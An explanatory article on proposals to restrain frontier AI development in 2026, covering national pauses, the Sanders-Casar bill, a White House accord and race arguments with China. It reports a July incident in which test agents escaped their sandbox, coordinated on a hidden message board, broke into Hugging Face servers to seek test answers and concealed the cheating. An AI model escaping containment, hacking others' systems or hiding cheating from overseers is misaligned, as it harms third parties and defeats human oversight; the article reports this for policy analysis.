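# Unilateral and multilateral restraint on AI development: national pauses, allied controls, bans on firms and a global prohibition

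## The kinds of restraint and the situation in late 2026

Restraint on AI development is any law, treaty or commitment that limits how quickly the most capable AI systems improve, how capable they may become, or who may build, sell or buy them. A government can set such limits at home on its own, agree on them with allies, apply them to a named company, or seek a treaty that binds every country. Calls for a pause date back at least to a 2023 open letter. In September 2026, the leaders of four of the largest AI companies said within nine hours of one another that the technology should advance more slowly. None proposed stopping, and the commitments the US government has since obtained from the industry cover audits and oversight rather than the speed of development.

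### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. California State Assembly staff distinguish these models, which can perform a broad range of functions, from software that makes predictions for a single purpose, such as screening job applicants. Because the frontier advances, a law that defines it by a fixed numerical threshold will cover quite ordinary models within a few years unless someone keeps revising the threshold.

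*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal values until it performs well. Developers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

*Superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, and proposals to ban it define it differently. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, covers only AI so far beyond human performance that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.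 Nobody could safely test a system for that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice those limits mostly determine what is banned.

A third usage of "super intelligence" is unrelated to the other two. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). US government documents that use it after that date usually mean AI of any kind.

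*Pacing* slows the rate at which models become more capable. A *pause* is a temporary halt to building more capable models. A *prohibition* bans building AI above a stated level and has no fixed end.

Press coverage in September often failed to distinguish these terms. Roll Call wrote of industry calls for a "pause", but the executives had asked for something milder. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

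Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, attributes the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin explains that people in the industry expect somebody to invent any technology that can be invented. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most one can do is slow development enough for safeguards to catch up.

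### Whom a measure binds and what it limits

Proposals differ in which actors they bind and which activity they limit. That activity may be training a model, releasing it to the public, buying or selling chips, or gaining access to a market. Any group of actors could in principle accept any of these limits, but certain combinations of actors and limits recur.

| Whom it binds | What it usually limits | What it might look like |
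|---|---|---|
| One firm (a firm-specific ban) | Market access, government contracts, supplies | A government bars a named company's models from sale |
| One country (unilateral restraint) | Training and release | A national pause until safety rules exist |
| An alliance (allied controls) | Training by its own firms, and chip sales to rivals | Common safety standards together with shared export licensing |
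| Every country | Training and chips | A treaty that caps the computing power any developer may use |

These restraints have different effects. A company barred from a market loses customers but can keep developing AI. If it is barred from releasing a model, it can still train the model and use it internally. Chip controls are unusual because they can constrain a country without its agreement, since the countries that make the chips can refuse to sell to it.

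### Why compute is the usual point of control

Governments that want to limit training can control little besides the supply of advanced chips. Methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Advanced chips are physical, expensive and supplied by very few companies. The American company Nvidia designs more of the chips for frontier AI than anyone else. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones and depends on machines for printing the finest circuits that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A handful of governments can therefore restrict the supply by requiring export licences. Developers install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city, which makes the largest sites hard to hide from satellites or grid operators.

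Only large clusters are visible in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide ban, sets a far lower threshold in its model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The treaty would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022. MIRI chose the figure to leave out most household and personal use. But 16 H100s fit in two servers, which satellites can't detect, so a treaty with this threshold would have to track the chips themselves from the factory onward.

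### Why each actor says it cannot slow alone

The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

Two AI companies can be in much the same position. Each can win the market by carrying on while its rival slows, or lose it by slowing while its rival carries on, so both carry on even if both would rather that everyone slowed. Martin argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and he extends the point to Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a lot of money at stake. In mid-September both were preparing to sell shares to the public at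 valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had just postponed OpenAI's offering. An agreement between competitors to hold back may also break antitrust law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Governments give the same reason, but about rival countries rather than rival firms. Amodei argues that democracies can slow only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed further. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless an international agreement comes with it.

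The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race even when it is certain that the other has stopped, so a deal needs penalties to last. The companies say they would slow down if they were sure their rivals would too. If so, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and reliable inspection might be enough. Which model fits AI depends largely on how dangerous each side thinks it would be to win the race, and public statements are poor evidence of that.

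Some critics doubt that the companies need government action to slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies. Altman partly conceded the point when he said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

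### Autumn 2026

An incident in July did most to change the debate. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on their own, and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got round both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left each other messages in a shared internal system, reached the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The break-in did not help the agents, most of which already had the correct answer and wrongly believed that the grader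 would demand more.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company traced the connection the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an earlier security problem in July did not know about the board.

OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at the company's offices on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to a summary of the findings in the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, about 700 agents took part in the attack and the board carried about 70,000 messages and files.

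The direct harm was small. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no better behaved but more capable, could seize control of much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and the incident alone cannot confirm it. The incident is directly relevant to deciding what to limit, because a rule that governed only public release would not have covered the model chiefly responsible. OpenAI had built that model for internal research and did not intend to release it. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that it would pace capabilities when its safeguards required it.

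In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September and set out a three-step plan: outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz observed at the time that the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant and that nothing similar was happening in China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came out against a coordinated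 slowdown in the days after the essay appeared.

Speaking at the United Nations on 22 September, President Trump rejected proposals for international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme" and likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He described AI as a race in which the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). Sanders and Casar published their bill the next day, in the same week that Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting the United States.

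The administration's own answer came on 29 September, when Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino describes four layers of control that they accepted:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use;
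- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them again;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text allows for later legislation. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). None of the four layers limits training, compute or the speed of progress, so the accord is neither a pause nor pacing as defined above, although outside auditors could one day help to verify either.

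The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same date each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

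### Five positions

People who accept much of this account still disagree about what governments should do next, and their answers fall into five broad positions.

1. One country, most plausibly the United States, should pause its own frontier development first, whether or not others do the same.
2. No country should accept limits that its rivals do not share, because the rivals would use the time to catch up or overtake it.
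3. Friendly countries should set joint rules for their own AI companies and jointly control what rivals can buy.
4. Governments should act against the particular companies and models that they consider dangerous, by shutting them out of markets, government work or supplies.
5. All countries should prohibit the development of superintelligence and enforce the ban through control of compute.

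## The case for one country pausing first

Few people support a national pause without qualification, but two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, have proposed one. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Neither measure would depend on what China or any other country did.

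### The reasons for going first

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. This reason for a domestic pause applies even if rivals are reckless, because their recklessness does not make American products safer.

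If American and Chinese developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%. If the United States stopped, the chance would fall to 10%. By this measure, an American pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the Chinese risk above 19%, perhaps because Chinese developers went further than they otherwise would have. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out any harm to a country from falling behind, which is the main objection to pausing alone.

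The sponsors also object to companies choosing how much risk the public should bear. Casar calls cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck". The companies have made their own promises. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too advanced to operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Sanders's office says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. The companies could reply that the conditions for stopping have not yet arisen, but the sponsors want to stop each company from judging that for itself.

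At least two people inside the industry agree, though their endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the bill was endorsed by Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the current path.

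Another argument applies mainly to the United States. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) notes that virtually all of the leading AI companies are American, so an American pause would halt most frontier development at once. It might also slow developers elsewhere, who save time by studying the leaders' published methods and copying their models. Without new American models, they would have to make the next advances themselves, and they might feel less need to hurry. But even a slower follower gains on a leader that has stopped, so the value of this argument depends on how long the follower would need to catch up.

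The last reason to pause first is that other governments have little reason to believe a country that asks them to stop while its own companies speed up. A law that already binds those companies is better evidence of intent than a speech, because it is public, requires sacrifice and is slow to repeal. PauseAI's *FAQ* adds that China may be receptive, since it was the only country to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council met to discuss AI safety. But a country that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation. The permanent ban would also be a stronger signal than the pause in the bill, which would end once American rules were in place, whether or not anyone else had stopped.

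Some people want an agreement with China before the pause, or at least alongside it. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged their objection and said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good answer to companies that want no regulation until a treaty exists, but it is less convincing to people who accept regulation and fear that China would use the pause to gain ground, because other industries' safety rules rarely raise that problem.

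### What the bill would do

The bill bans any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first was narrowed in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as AI that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text introduced on 23 September requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equals people no longer meets this definition. The second definition covers AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as one form of disempowerment, which could cover a great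 deal.

The bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on what happens when a model has one. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The September summary suggests a middle course, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. Under that approach, a company could keep its model once it had removed the dangerous ability.

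The pause would immediately stop work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work could resume once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause has no end date, a president who opposed it could shorten it by rushing the rules through, and a Congress that supported it could prolong it by withholding money for staff.

After the pause, developers and sellers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Requiring plans before development would cover even models that a company never intends to release, such as the one chiefly responsible for July's break-in at Hugging Face.

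Individuals who broke the pause or the ban, or tried to get round either, could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies that did so would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) explains this as dissolution by a court, and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act, which caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but its executives can't treat prison that way.

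The department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. According to its summary, the bill would also make allied coordination and export controls part of US policy. The United States would act first but would not rely only on its example to persuade other countries, because export controls would let it hinder those that carried on development.

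Sanders had already attempted a national halt in March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). That bill would stop new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would limit future computing power but leave companies free to train models in the data centres they already have, whereas the September bill limits the training itself.

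The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors have kept pressing for it since Amodei proposed his own legislation to slow development. Safety experts warn that his plan would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Sanders had already responded to milder plans in September by comparing AI development to a race towards a cliff, where the driver has to "hit the brakes" and not just ease off the accelerator.

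### Would the ban already cover a leading model?

Leading AI models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Ganglani, a software developer, was therefore too confident in writing in October 2026 that no current model comes close to general superhuman performance. Ganglani may well be right, though, that the best models still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle.

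Whether Astra beats humans "in most domains" depends on which humans and which domains count. Suppose a test covers 100 kinds of mental work, and a model beats a typical adult at 80 of them but the leading specialists at only 30. The model would count as superintelligent, and therefore be illegal, only if the comparison is with typical adults. How the domains are divided matters just as much. If programming counts as ten domains rather than one, a model that is strong at programming gets nine domains closer to the limit. Astra may already be over the limit when compared with typical adults, but it probably is not when compared with the best specialist in each field.

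The second definition is less likely to apply. OpenAI's agents broke into one company's servers in July, but disempowering humanity would require far greater abilities. Testing for those abilities directly would be too dangerous, so a regulator would have to infer whether a system has them from its lesser abilities.

Astra would be most exposed under the precursor clause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents in the July incident tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their instructions. Those were earlier models, but it would be surprising if a more capable successor could not deceive people. The ability to "modify its own functions" is harder to define. Ganglani points out that software that automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of self-improvement. If precursor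 abilities are grounds for a ban, the bill might outlaw most leading models on the day it took effect, but if they are warning signs, the department would only have to watch those models closely.

The pause would cover further work on Astra regardless of how these questions were answered. In 2024, PauseAI used the same figure, 10^25 operations, as one test of whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A flagship model of late 2026 almost certainly exceeds that figure.

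The new department, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. It could not imprison anyone by itself, because prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that a system met the definition. A company facing dissolution could also contest that in court. Before the department opened, developers would have to judge for themselves whether a new model was illegal. The pause is much easier to obey than the ban in those first months, since developers already count the operations they use in training.

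### PauseAI and the British bill

PauseAI's statements support a national pause as a first step but suggest that it would not last without a treaty. One sentence in its 2024 proposal supports the common reading that the group wants countries to stop alone: "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now." The proposal singled out the United States, and California in particular. It also said that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long if others carry on, so the pause has to be global. PauseAI (2026) repeated this second point in the April version of its proposal. The FAQ says that the group is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China would need to sign. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* concedes that a national or local pause might fail because other countries would continue.

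Other well-known advocates are more reluctant still. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". The post, an imaginary argument between a supporter and an opponent, appeared before the bill. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, who does not want any one country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". It also quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. The post includes a challenge to name anyone who is demanding a unilateral pause. Sanders and Casar could now fairly be named, though they also want a worldwide ban.

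A similar bill in Britain's parliament, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because parliament gives them little time. A British ban would stop much less frontier work than an American one, but it could still add to the pressure for a treaty.

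### Objections to the definition

Although he urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI as too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and worries that vague tests would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". For example, an administration could find that a disfavoured company's model was superintelligent and that a friendly company's similar model was not.

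Marcus was responding to the announcement of 3 September. The later text dealt with part of the complaint by requiring a system to exceed human performance in most areas, but it did not make this easier to measure. Ganglani also objects that the two definitions are joined by "or", so a narrow system could fall under the ban if it could design a sufficiently deadly pathogen. Someone worried about catastrophe would see that as a strength of the bill, but a company lawyer would struggle to tell engineers in advance which systems they may train.

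Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber capability and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. Nobody would have to define where superintelligence begins, because the developer would carry the burden of proof for anything beyond the frontier. Regulators would still have to decide where the frontier lies and how much assurance is enough, but they would do so for a particular application with evidence in front of them, which is easier than defining in advance a kind of system that does not yet exist.

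The bill already works partly in this way. Its charters and approvals would require developers of advanced AI to satisfy the department, and only the permanent ban needs a definition of superintelligence. Congress could drop or narrow the ban and keep the rest. The sponsors would then lose a safeguard, because a licensing department could end up approving what it was set up to prevent, while only Congress can lift a statutory ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, has asked for "a more measured approach". Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban. He had earlier called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

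### Whether firms would move abroad

A national pause would achieve much less if the companies it bound could continue their work abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists restrictive federal regulation among the reasons they might try to move, but concludes that the executive branch could easily stop them and probably would. Existing export controls could prevent a company from shipping large numbers of chips out of the country, and other laws could block the financial transactions a move would require.

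This reply is strong where a company would have to move its hardware abroad, but weaker where it might use chips already in foreign data centres. A pause would therefore have to cover American companies' training abroad as well as at home, which raises questions about how far American law can reach.

A country that paused would find it harder to keep its researchers than its chips. Researchers can emigrate and take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them, and a long pause would give the most ambitious a reason to leave. But they could not train a frontier model without a very large supply of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control most of that supply. Emigration would mainly help a country that had the chips but lacked the expertise. In most other countries, export controls on chips would limit what the researchers could build.

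## The case against restraint that rivals do not share

People who oppose a national pause usually cite China as the reason, but they disagree about whether to slow down if rivals did too. In September 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any government attempt to slow AI down. Others would accept a slowdown, or even a full stop, if rival countries did the same and inspectors could confirm it. If China offered to halt under inspection, supporters of mutual restraint would have what they asked for, while Trump would still object to the lost growth.

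### Officials who reject a slowdown

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expected to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). Kovac also quotes him as saying "we have to be careful". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports him as saying that the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice. In a post about a week earlier, he had called the existential threat a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Roytburg notes that Trump also stressed his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies in that post. Trump rejected general limits on the technology but kept the option of punishing individual firms.

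Johnson's argument relies much more on China. In remarks that the Office of the Speaker of the House (2026) published in March, he promised to "regulate only where we must" and warned that the window for American leadership would not stay open indefinitely. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he urged Congress to resist an "emergency moratorium" and proposed a meeting with company leaders to find the right balance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). On 15 September, he said a moratorium would take away the country's edge and harm national security, but companies that wanted to slow down should do so without the government telling them to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected a transnational agency for AI, though he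 expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other.

These statements are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose to slow down, China would gain just as much ground as if Congress had ordered them to. Johnson's position makes sense only if he expects companies to slow down only slightly by choice, or trusts them more than Congress to judge when slowing down is worth losing ground to China.

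Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the strongest claims about what losing the AI race to China would mean. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Taken literally, the second claim would justify running any risk of an accident to stay ahead.

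Bessent's other statements suggest that he does not mean it literally. Later in September he insisted that AI companies, not the government, must bear responsibility for what they build (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). That could deter ordinary carelessness, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. In October he criticised "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would compare how they test advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*).

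### People who would slow down with others

Amodei set out his latest position in November. A pause, he writes, is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants development to slow, and he does not make this wait for China. He proposes American legislation with five elements:

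- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies;
- speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without needing people;
- pacing of the frontier.

Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators and has begun working with them. On this view, rivals affect how far a country can slow down but need not stop it from starting. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Amodei told CBS News in September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise does not depend on China, but it leaves the judgement to the company, which Sanders and Casar object to.

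Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does, including Yudkowsky, hold the stricter view that no country should stop until its rivals do. Yudkowsky's position is consistent if he expects a national pause merely to move the dangerous work elsewhere. It also gives him a strong reason to seek a treaty quickly, since he believes the danger grows while everyone waits.

Without that effort, a demand for mutual restraint has the same effect as rejecting restraint. Before the UN meetings in September, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg reports that the United States and China both abstained. Each can now point to the other as a reason to carry on. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has since taken towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would help both governments handle an accident,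 but neither could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

### Would the winner gain lasting power?

The argument from national advantage is that the first country to build very capable AI would gain military and economic power that others could not later match. On this view, AI able to do AI research would help to build a better successor, which would then do the research faster. If this happened quickly enough, a lead of a few months could become permanent. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

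*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear such a lead might let its holder find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either could make the enemy's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even efforts directed by a superintelligence. Other analysts expect any advantage to be brief because spies would steal it. New designs also have to go through procurement and production, which could take years however clever the designer was.

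This premise is empirical, but nobody can test it until somebody has built such a system. A government that saw even a 20% chance of permanent inferiority would still have reason to worry about falling behind.

The argument also assumes that a rival would take the lead if the United States gave it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. The United States has also loosened controls on some advanced chips sold to China, which would be odd if the two countries were in a race for survival.

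But public conduct cannot rule out a secret programme, and even a rival that is not racing can overtake a country that has stopped.

### Would an authoritarian state use it worse?

Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His position rests on both a forecast of what such a state would do with the technology and a value judgement that rule by a democracy, with all its faults, would be better.

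Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear, because a totalitarian government with superintelligence could manipulate and coerce people much more effectively. They add that an American monopoly could give a would-be dictator in the United States the same tools. Even if the United States won the race, it would need legal limits on its own government's use of AI to prevent this.

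Commentators in China see the motive differently. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Americans always assume others "will do to them what they would do to others". Another commentator, Ma Jihua, said that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Both are interested observers quoted in a government newspaper, and their remarks do not show that China would use AI well. Their suspicion still matters, because China is unlikely to join a slowdown it sees as a way to keep it behind.

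### What would a pause give up?

Amodei began as a biologist and says he moved into AI in 2014 because it seemed the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. He expects AI to greatly advance medicine and science and reduce poverty. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think continued scaling would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Sceptics answer that experiments, factories and institutions would hold progress back.

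Even if the optimists are right, a temporary pause delays most of these benefits rather than destroying them. Suppose that AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, but that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe at the start that would prevent them all. The expected benefit is 90% of 50 years' worth, or 45 years' worth. A one-year pause would leave 49 years, so matching that expected benefit would require about a 91.8% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The pause would therefore increase the expected benefit if it cut the risk from 10% to below about 8.2%. It might not cut the risk at all if developers did nothing useful with the time.

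The size of the benefits and the change in risk are empirical questions, but weighing them requires a value judgment. A patient who dies this year of a disease that AI might have cured gains nothing from a cure next year. Someone who gives special weight to people alive now will therefore see delay as a much greater loss than someone who counts the lives of future generations, who will consider the loss small. A pause on training need not take away existing models, so researchers could keep using them on medical problems.

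A related premise is that countries need capable models for defence. Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A defender might use such systems to find and fix software flaws before an attacker could exploit them. If the attacker's models improved during a pause and the defender's did not, this protection would weaken.

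Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields. Rendall and colleagues report concern that AI could favour attackers by helping them to design new biological weapons, and say that steering the technology towards defence needs more research. Attackers can also use the leading country's own models. Martin told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had just reported attempts by users in unnamed countries to use its model Claude for research that could help to build bioweapons. A pause in the United States would therefore limit some attackers as well as defenders, at least until models from elsewhere were as good.

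### The cost to the economy

Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of US gross domestic product in 2027, which is more than $750 billion in an economy of over $30 trillion. He expects any decision that hurt the leading companies to affect the whole economy. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, although the executives had asked only for slower progress. An order to stop would presumably have alarmed investors more.

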